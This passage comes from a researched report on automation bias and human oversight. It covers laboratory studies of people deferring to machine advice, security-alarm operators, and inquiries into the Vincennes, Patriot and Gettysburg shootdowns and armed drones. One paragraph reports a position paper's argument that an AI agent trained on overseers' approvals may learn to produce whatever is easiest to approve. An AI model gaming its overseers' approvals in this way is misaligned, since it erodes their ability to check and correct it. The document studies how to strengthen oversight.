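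Professionals make the same errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check. Virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway, and afterwards wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone would not justify a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also ran simulated flights with pilots of computerised aircraft, and found that the pilots tended to remember confirming signs that had never appeared. A security manager who asks an operator why they approved an alert may therefore get a sincere but inaccurate answer.

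In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, that it appears when other tasks compete for attention, and that practice alone doesn't eliminate it. They also found that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Experience can still reduce it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least and most experienced radiologists both graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced graded about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%.

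### Advice that nobody can check

Skitka's students could have found the right answer by looking at a gauge. A security operator often has only a few seconds of dark video and may not be able to tell whether a warning is correct, even after looking carefully.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of uncertainty with a simulated drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it agreed or disagreed at random. Participants did not learn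 during the task whether any answer was correct.

The 135 participants in the first experiment changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after a disagreement. In the second experiment, 423 online participants changed their identification in 67.3% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer and became more confident.

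The robot's appearance mattered little. In the second experiment, participants gave way to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements and to a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box in 65.1%. A text alert on an operator's screen could therefore influence the operator about as much as a lifelike robot would. Participants' confidence in their own first answer mattered more. In the first experiment, it averaged 66% among those who stood by that answer and 49% among those who gave way.

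Taking advice when unsure is reasonable, especially from someone who seems more capable, and participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They also had little chance of discovering that it was guessing. A robot that was right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, would have disagreed with people as accurate as those in the first experiment in about four of 12 rounds, while the random robot disagreed in six. Few people would notice that difference without feedback. The experiments show that uncertain people defer to a machine, but not that they defer to it more than to a colleague, because no group received the same random advice from a person.

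People may also defer to a robot they face in person. Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had 26 volunteers follow a guide robot through a building, then set off a fire alarm without warning and filled the area with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot in the emergency, although half had just seen it guide them badly. In one small follow-up, the robot directed people to a dark room with furniture piled up inside. Computerworld's *People trusted robot an emergency even when it led them astray* reported that two followed its directions and two stayed beside it instead of leaving by a fire exit.

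Robinette's team offered several explanations besides trust, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*. The volunteers may have sensed that they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought that the experiment required it. Only mistakes during the emergency persuaded people to stop following the robot, and some followed it even then. CBS News reported that participants had been less willing to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency. Pressure may explain the difference. Better-controlled tests would help, but Holbrook (2023) points out that it is hard to stage an emergency that is convincing, safe, and acceptable to an ethics board.

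Robinette's volunteers were in the position of the people a security robot addresses, rather than its operator. If people obey a robot this readily, a mistaken order to leave may have more effect than the robot's owner expects, even though such an order is low on the response ladder.

### Who trusts too much

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice, those with a little more relied on it too much, and at the highest levels of experience this over-reliance levelled off. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject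 overestimate their understanding of it. Participants' answers also depended on how competent the researchers had told them the adviser was, which is a concern where operators have learned about their software mainly from the company that sells it.

In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues think military education and teaching about AI may explain this, but say they can't prove it. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and the public had answered nearly two years earlier or more, when many people had less experience of AI. A newly hired guard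 with an afternoon's training on an alert system may be more like the people who know a little about AI than like the cadets.

### When most alarms are false

In these experiments, the machine was usually right or at least seemed competent. Many security operators instead work with a detector whose alarms are nearly all false, so the danger is that they stop believing it.

James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton studied how often people respond to unreliable alarms in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995). Their participants worked on another task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true, depending on the group. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so people whose alarms were true a quarter of the time answered roughly a quarter of them. This is a poor strategy for someone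 who can't tell true alarms from false ones, because they are as likely to ignore a true alarm as a false one. If operators did the same with alarms that are real 1% of the time, they would ignore nearly every intruder, although the experiment didn't test odds that low.

Looking at every alarm doesn't solve the problem either, because people get worse at finding things that are rarely there. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers, who had no machine advising them, missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only one image in 100 did. When tools were rare, they learned to expect nothing and gave up searching sooner.

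False alarms don't always have this effect. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), by Christopher Wickens and colleagues, examined nearly 500 collision alerts at five American air traffic control centres. About 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. They were already watching the aircraft on radar and often acted before the alert sounded. An operator who sees a site only when an alert opens a video clip has no such independent view. The false-alarm rate was also much lower than the 99% in the earlier base-rate example.

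People may also reject good advice from a system that has no long history of false alarms. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which a single failure increased distrust of a normally reliable system. An operator who once sent the police to what turned out to be a fox may dismiss the next alert too quickly.

An operator can make both kinds of mistake in one night, dismissing most alarms while assuming that nothing is happening on cameras that haven't raised one. Reducing false alarms would help with the first habit but could strengthen the second. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A site that upgrades its detector should therefore expect its operators to make fewer mistakes,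 but also different ones. They will approve a larger share of the remaining false alarms because most alarms will now be real.

### What happens over months

These experiments were short. Skitka's students flew for 67 minutes in total, and the cadets typically finished their survey in 12 minutes. The participants had no job to lose, and their mistakes hurt nobody. Professional operators might take more care because the consequences are real, or less care after hundreds of quiet nights. The experiments measured how well people checked the machine, but they didn't test whether operators who check badly go on to hand their decisions over to it, or whether their managers make that change for them.

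The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that working alongside a machine for a long time makes the human's job harder. Designers automate a process because they believe a machine will do it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The machine takes over the routine work that kept the operator in practice and leaves the unusual cases, which need the most skill. The operator also has to watch a process in which almost nothing happens, which even motivated people can't do well for more than about half an hour. A guard who used to walk the site knew which door sticks and who works late on Thursdays. After two years of watching a replacement robot's clips instead, the guard may have lost the knowledge needed to tell when the robot is wrong.

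Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend this argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more than its user can read and keeps asking for approval, so the user starts approving without looking. The user also loses the skill needed to judge the work, because the agent does it. Finally, if a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the next version on them, the system may learn to produce whatever is easiest to approve.

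The last step could also occur in security if a vendor retrains its detector on operators' verdicts. Every false alarm that a tired operator approved would then train the detector to raise more like it. The other steps fit security less closely. Checking whether a person is inside a fence takes less expertise than checking a long chain of software commands, so the operator has less skill to lose. To the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results to read, while an agent asks for permission to act, which requires its user to follow a plan as it unfolds. That explains why adapting might be harder, but only long-term studies of the same overseers could show whether people fail to adapt.

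Faas and colleagues followed overseers through a three-month university term. Eight statistics tutors reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week alongside their normal teaching. They found the work repetitive and worried most that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. After about two months, the researchers changed the interface. Tutors valued a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page where they could discuss interesting ones with each other. A one-off revision of the assistant based on their comments made the purpose of the work clearer, but they still doubted that their reviews had any effect.

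The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught, so it can't show that bored reviewers check badly. It does suggest that guards could make an inexpensive improvement by telling security operators what they found after an alert. Like the tutors, operators often have reason to wonder whether the alerts they pass on mattered.

### Remedies

The most obvious remedies are to tell people to check and to add a second person. Skitka tested both with 144 students in the same flight simulator. Half of the crews had one person and half had two. Some crews were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, others were told that they must, and a third group was taught about automation bias and how to avoid it. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared beside every instruction.

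The second person made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did the on-screen reminder. The co-pilot in the two-person crews had multiplication problems to solve as well as instruments to watch, but a second guard on a night shift is also likely to have other work. Students who were taught about the bias followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 among those ordered to verify. The teaching didn't help them catch events that the aid failed to announce, perhaps because knowing that the software misses things doesn't tell an operator where to look.

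Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can lead to the wrong remedy, because training and new procedures don't address every cause of behaviour that looks like too much trust. For example, an operator with a queue of alerts may never open the unflagged cameras because there is no time. Teaching that operator to be more sceptical wouldn't help, but shortening the queue might.

Making people answerable for their accuracy has had mixed results. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make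 errors, but the feeling may not have caused the checking, since careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. A contract clause naming the operator as responsible is more like the accountability imposed on the pilots than the kind that reduced the students' errors.

Planted tests have better support. Airports insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they catch. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with immediate feedback, reduced misses in the longer stretches of rare targets that followed. Misses fell partly because people became more willing to report a target, which also produces more false alarms. A security site that copied the method would therefore need the harmless decoys suggested earlier as well as staged intrusions.

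Testing operators with staged intrusions would also take patience, because a few trials give only a rough estimate. If an operator catches 16 of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to test people who oversee AI agents, and giving anyone who misses them a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring operators this closely is workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the data to rate employees, and that people may learn to do well on the measure instead of the job.

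Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that overseers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared several designs that made people think before accepting an AI system's advice. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did, but participants liked them least. Holbrook's experiments suggest a limit to this remedy. Every participant committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Since nobody saw the robot's answer first, the experiments can't show whether committing early helped. It did leave a record of each person's first answer, which an employer could compare with the final decision.

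Most alert systems make an independent judgement impossible because operators receive only flagged clips, so they know before watching that the software has raised an alert. To get an independent judgement, a site would have to mix in clips that the software had classified as harmless and hide which were which. This would take operators' time, though a small sample each shift might be enough, and it would also reveal some of the intruders that the software had missed.

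The case for rotation rests on older research. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed submarines late in their shifts. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half-hour, but this decline did not appear when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Mitchell and colleagues propose a variation in which people alternate between doing a task with and without AI, to maintain their skills as well as their attention. For a guard, that could mean half a shift at the screen and half on foot. Many sites bought the robot to avoid paying for a second guard, but this arrangement would require one to cover the screen while the first is on foot.

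## Official inquiries: air-defence crews who had seconds to decide

The volunteers in these experiments hurt nobody when they accepted a machine's bad advice, but air-defence crews have faced much the same task with live missiles. After some of the crews' worst mistakes, investigators reconstructed what the equipment showed and how people responded, in one case almost second by second.

Engineers automated air defence early because attacking missiles leave so little time. The Silkworm anti-ship missiles that Iran had around the Strait of Hormuz in the 1980s, for example, had flight times of seconds. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, judges that shooting down a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part in each step. Aircraft are slower, but an airliner heading for a warship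 still covers five or six miles a minute. Rear Admiral William Fogarty observed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that naval weapons could hit targets at longer range than sensors could evaluate them, and could often react faster. A crew may therefore be able to destroy an aircraft before they can identify it.

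### What the crew could stop

Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence system, links a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects but doesn't fire unless an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the operator is a gate in semi-automatic mode and a switch in automatic mode. Operators can also abort a missile in flight, or prevent firing in either mode by putting the launchers on standby. Hawley complains that automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence the computer's reasoning before it acts.

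Aegis, the US Navy's equivalent, could also automate everything from tracking a target to firing at it, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024). But people controlled the launch on the day it became notorious. An officer had to order the crew to take the target, another crew member pressed a button to authorise firing, and the captain turned a key. One of the ship's close-range guns was in automatic mode, but its "hold fire" setting was on.

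Each operator could select an aircraft and read its course, speed, altitude and identification signals on a small display. The captain and his senior officers mainly watched large screens that showed a map of the area but couldn't show altitude in real time.

### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared. Iran Air flight 655 took off from there for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The ship's radar picked it up at 47 nautical miles.

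A sailor checked the flight schedule and found no match. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a time difference between the two airports, and the flight's late departure.

About three minutes after the airliner took off, an operator announced a military identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Aircraft send such codes through identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers radio queries. The airliner was sending only a code that civilian aircraft use. The operator had selected the airliner on the screen, but the IFF reader didn't automatically follow a selected aircraft, and it stayed pointed at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there and been carried to the ship by unusual atmospheric conditions.

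The crew now labelled the airliner an F-14. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. The ship broadcast repeated warnings, but the pilot didn't answer. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy climbing to monitor the distress frequency, and that the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were for. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. A month earlier, a British Airways flight had followed another American warship's instruction to turn and had a near miss with a second civilian aircraft.

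Meanwhile one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots so the other could fire, throwing books and equipment across the control room. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off. Then the crew member responsible for tracking information began reporting that the aircraft was descending. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, Rogers decided to fire. The missiles hit the airliner eight miles away, killing all 290 people on board. Rogers had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds.

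The ship's data tapes contradicted much of what the crew had believed:

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Direction | Climbing throughout | Descending |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification | A code that civilian aircraft use | That type of code plus a military one |

The airliner did descend to 7,800 feet, but only as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the missiles hit. Some of the crew seem to have misremembered that as its altitude when they launched the missiles.

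### Whether this was automation bias

The crew showed the opposite of automation bias when judging the aircraft's altitude. Their consoles showed it climbing, but they believed colleagues who said it was descending. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the altitude on a display directly in front of him, but passed on the reports of descent without looking at it. He said he "had no reason to doubt" the people who made them.

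The F-14 label looks more like automation bias, because it started with a machine reading and the crew kept it despite evidence against it. One crew member queried the aircraft again and got only the civilian-type code, but remained convinced it was an F-14. However, the machine may have correctly read a signal from a different aircraft.

Navy medical staff suggested that stress had made the crew member who reported the descent unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack he expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment". Ding prefers to blame information overload and poor displays. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company developing Aegis, had argued for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads or on paper.

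Ding also cites a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, in which Aegis changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who called up the old number would have seen an aircraft that really was descending. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link between ships. But in his own timeline, an operator called up the old number a minute or two before the launch and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots, very close to the 445 knots the crew reported. The match could be a coincidence, but it makes a confusing display at least as plausible an explanation as confusion among the crew.

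His superiors disagreed about how much the altitude mattered, and the data tapes can't resolve this because they can't show what would have changed Rogers's mind. General George Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have settled the issue.

The Vincennes case therefore mainly suggests that adding approvals doesn't help if they all depend on the same mistaken report. It is only weak evidence that people hand their decisions to machines. Besides the order, the button and the key, Rogers sought the regional commander's approval for the engagement. The commander agreed on condition that the ship first warn the aircraft, but he had no usable live data to check the claim that it was an F-14. The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, had its own radar picture. Its captain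 judged the aircraft harmless, and two of his crew recalled identifying it as a regular Iranian flight. They had an easier job, since nobody was attacking their ship and the aircraft wasn't flying towards it.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions, so the battery's crew believed it was coming for them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

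The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and were broad enough to include a Tornado starting its descent. British investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq had. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's IFF query, most likely because of a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. A second IFF code might have identified it, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through another battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

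The crew followed their rules of engagement. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched the missile but did not specify the mode.

Automatic mode was central to the loss of a US Navy F/A-18 in early April. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired, so they ordered launchers onto standby but left the system in automatic. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the screens, and the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic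 mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker, searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile, detected the F/A-18 instead, and the missile hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

The standby setting seemed to ensure that a person approved each launch, but taking the launchers off standby, a decision the crew had only seconds to make, allowed the system to fire automatically. A security firm could make the same mistake by muting a robot's automatic warnings until a supervisor has looked at the video. If the supervisor unmutes the speaker to talk to someone, the robot might start issuing its own orders.

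The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, whereas the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. It also found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Its task force said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

### How crews learned to trust the system

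When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. Early studies, in which Hawley took part, had found that the computer handled unusual or ambiguous aircraft badly. Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and there are more chances for mistakes.

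Then the Army gave Patriot the ability to shoot at short-range ballistic missiles. Semi-automatic mode was too slow for these, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army was delighted with the system, although there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft and outside scientists disputed how many Scuds it had stopped. In Hawley's account, the Army then became complacent. It kept using automatic mode, assigned less experienced crews and cut their training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble, but it had no effect.

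After the 2003 shootings, a general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Laboratory work on vigilance suggests that asking people to try harder won't work. Hawley argues that if a crew lacks the training to overrule an automated system, the system is in practice fully automated. The requirement for "positive human control" remained in force throughout, but people thought they had met it if someone was sitting at the console.

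This is close to slippage as defined here. A new kind of target justified automatic mode, success made it routine, and cuts to training then weakened the human check. It isn't a pure case, because Hawley says the Army chose to keep using automatic mode against advice. Hawley argued against that choice for years and so isn't a neutral witness, but the 1992 paper shows that the criticism wasn't hindsight.

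### Whether a minimal human role became normal

Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons often say that humans must keep "meaningful" control, but they have not agreed on what that means. Bode (2021), summarising Bode and Watts's study *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), argues that decades of developing, testing and using automated air defences have gradually reduced human control in specific situations and set a precedent for how much control is enough. If so, the standard fell without anyone having to agree to lower it. The study covers 28 systems, and Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021) cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defences, so such a precedent could spread widely.

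Patriot's history between 1984 and 2003 fits this argument well, but Vincennes fits it poorly, because people there had plenty of control over the launch and used it badly. The response to the 2003 shootings also counts against a simple version of the argument. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control rather than accepting the crews' minimal role as normal. A standard can slip for years without anyone noticing and still look unacceptable once someone examines it, though in this case the examination came after three deaths.

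Defenders of automatic modes can point to saturation attacks, in which so many ballistic missiles arrive together that operators who insist on approving each shot may be overwhelmed. Hawley accepts that near-autonomous operation is necessary in such cases. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas in 2003. The task force counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

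They can also say that accidents are rare, though this depends on whether one counts them per sortie or per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. But Patriot made only 11 engagements, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. (Ding gives 25%, counting three incidents among 12 engagements, but in one of the three an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery.) A pilot would reasonably care about the rate per sortie, but a crew about to fire should care about the rate per engagement. This is the base-rate problem again, with over 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile.

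Under the threshold rule from the theory section, two mistakes for every nine correct shots would justify firing at once if delay against a real missile did more than about 22% as much harm as a mistaken shot. A ballistic missile that might carry a chemical warhead easily meets that condition. But the ratio is an average across different kinds of target, and the case for firing at once at ballistic missiles doesn't justify firing as quickly at everything else on the screen. The Tornado was descending to land and would probably have lost its hostile label if the crew had waited.

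Like the accident reports that Rasmussen used, inquiries can't show how often oversight worked, because a crew that correctly holds fire rarely gets investigated. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's investigation, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft in the month before the shooting, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial flights. The investigators didn't examine how crews handled each one. Comparable records of how Patriot crews handled encounters are also missing, so nobody can say whether the operators of 2003 were unusually careless or had already prevented several other shootings. Inquiries are much better at establishing the order of events and finding fixable faults.

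Inquiries can also look for faults too narrowly. Ding counted more than 70 references to Rogers in the Vincennes report and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Ding argues that by the time operators can test military software, it is usually too late to change the design. On this view, Hawley's better-trained crews would still have struggled in 2003, because IFF gave them so little useful information.

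### What changed, and whether it lasted

After Vincennes, Fogarty and Crowe recommended sensible fixes for that morning's faults. Fogarty wanted an option to show altitude on the large screens, an IFF reader that followed the selected aircraft, and training for crews in identifying airliners in a war zone. Crowe also wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

After the Patriot shootings, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each shot. This restored a human check, and similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017. But ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission. In Hawley's view, the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, and it was lucky that Iraq had no more missiles to fire.

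Training improved less. The Army taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications, but it didn't lengthen their training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became really proficient. In tests of later software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. The Army maintained its rule about who may fire better than it maintained the skill to decide when, perhaps because an order costs little to keep in force, while training must be funded every year.

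The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Both measures address the problem that people can't compensate for a fault they don't know about.

The US Navy met that problem again on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 returning to its carrier in the Red Sea. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the ship's IFF system had malfunctioned and that a new shift had just taken over without knowing it. The new shift saw the returning jets as unknown contacts, although several other data sources should have shown that they were friendly. Both of the jet's crew members ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18, but that missile deactivated before impact. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed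 equipment behind the shooting. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy also blamed a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that people who might have challenged the mistake didn't do so firmly enough.

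## Military deployments: observation systems that were later used to strike

The Predator drone and Project Maven's software began as observation tools, and the United States later used both in its strikes. Aegis and Patriot, by contrast, were weapons from the start, so nobody had to decide whether to let them act. For both the Predator and Maven, using the system in strikes and removing human control were separate decisions.

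### The Predator

The Predator was a slow propeller aircraft that could circle for most of a day while sending live video to a crew on the ground. The US military first used it over Bosnia in 1995. It was unarmed and was designated RQ-1, in which the R stood for reconnaissance.

During the 1999 Kosovo war, a Predator drone crew could find a Serbian tank, but then had to describe its position to a strike jet pilot flying fast and high over a village full of similar roofs. The tank had often moved by the time the pilot found the right roof. Late in the war, the Air Force fitted a few Predators with lasers that could mark targets for other aircraft's bombs. It removed the lasers after the war ended, according to Richard Whittle's history *Predator* (2014).

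General John Jumper, who had commanded the US air forces in Europe during that war, took over Air Combat Command in early 2000 and wanted the lasers back on the drone. That spring he also ordered work on arming it with the Hellfire, a small laser-guided missile designed for helicopters. The CIA soon had the same problem. In September 2000 it flew unarmed Predators over Afghanistan, and one filmed a tall man in white robes who analysts judged was probably Osama bin Laden. A cruise missile would have taken several hours to hit him after the order was given, and he could have left by then.

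A Predator first fired a Hellfire missile in flight in February 2001, over a test range in Nevada. The legal and political questions took longer to settle. Government lawyers had to determine whether an armed drone violated a treaty with Russia on ground-launched missiles, and in September 2001 officials were still arguing about whether the CIA or the military should fire the drone's weapons. The first strike came on 7 October 2001, the opening night of the war in Afghanistan.

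Arming the drone added a new tool but kept the existing human check. A pilot on the ground fired the missile, and a second crew member held the laser on the target until the missile hit, so a strike still depended on the crew. The change was also deliberate, since a named general ordered it and senior officials argued about it for more than a year.

Arming the Predator removed a separate check on its targeting. When the drone only watched, a second crew in another aircraft had to find the target before anyone could bomb it. This check was weak because jets over Kosovo usually stayed above 15,000 feet. Once the drone carried missiles, the people who found the target could also strike it. Commanders and lawyers often watched the same video and added their opinions, but this did not provide a second view of the ground.

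The government also widened what the Predator could be used for, though the drone and its crew worked as before. Jumper had wanted to hit tanks in a war, but in November 2002 a CIA Predator killed six people in a car in Yemen, where the United States was not at war.

### Sentry guns in South Korea and Israel

South Korea must watch a border about 250 kilometres long all night, and guards get tired. In 2006 Samsung Techwin unveiled the SGR-A1, a fixed machine gun with cameras, a microphone and a loudspeaker. It could detect and track a person, demand a password and sound an alarm.

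Accounts differ on whether the gun could fire without a human decision. A Samsung engineer told IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that a human should make the final decision to shoot, but the magazine also reported that the gun had an automatic mode in which it could shoot without human approval. When the army tried the guns out at the border in 2010, a company spokesman told Stars and Stripes that they could not fire automatically. The army may have ordered a version without the automatic mode, or the company may have switched it off. The difference matters because someone could quickly switch a disabled mode back on.

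The argument for automatic fire was stronger in the Korean demilitarised zone than almost anywhere else, because civilians may not enter it and so nearly anyone a gun detects there should be a threat. But in October 2012 a North Korean soldier who wanted to defect crossed the zone and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks, and a gun that fired at anyone coming from the north would have shot him.

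Another Korean company, DoDAAM, makes a larger gun called the Super aEgis II. Its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, but every customer had asked for safeguards because they feared it would make a mistake. The company then required an operator to enter a password before the gun could fire. The buyers' concerns had restored human control over firing without an accident to prompt the change.

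Israel's guns are closer to the Predator case because the army added them to an existing observation system. Soldiers in control rooms, most of them young women, already watched cameras along the Gaza fence and called out troops when they saw someone approach, but the troops took time to arrive. From about 2008 the army gave some of these observers remote-controlled machine guns, developed by the state-owned company Rafael and mounted in armoured towers. Defense News had reported in 2007 that the army hoped eventually to automate the whole sequence, though officers said a person would have to stay in the loop at least at first. Human control lasted much longer than this plan implied. In the years that followed, an observer identified the target, a commander gave permission, and the observer fired.

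Keeping a person in control made the guns depend on a communications link. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the observation towers, their communications equipment and the guns, The New York Times reported that month. Observers who lost their video feed could not fire. Automatic guns would have depended less on the link, but they would have been just as easy to blow up, so autonomy may not have changed much that morning.

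### Ukraine: what happens when the link is cut

Drones in Ukraine routinely lose the connection to their operators. They carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, and nearly all of them need that connection to be continuous. Jamming, hills or distance can cut it. The most common attack drones are small quadcopters that a pilot flies through a video headset. They tend to lose the connection in the last few hundred metres before the target, where they drop low and the target's jammer is strongest.

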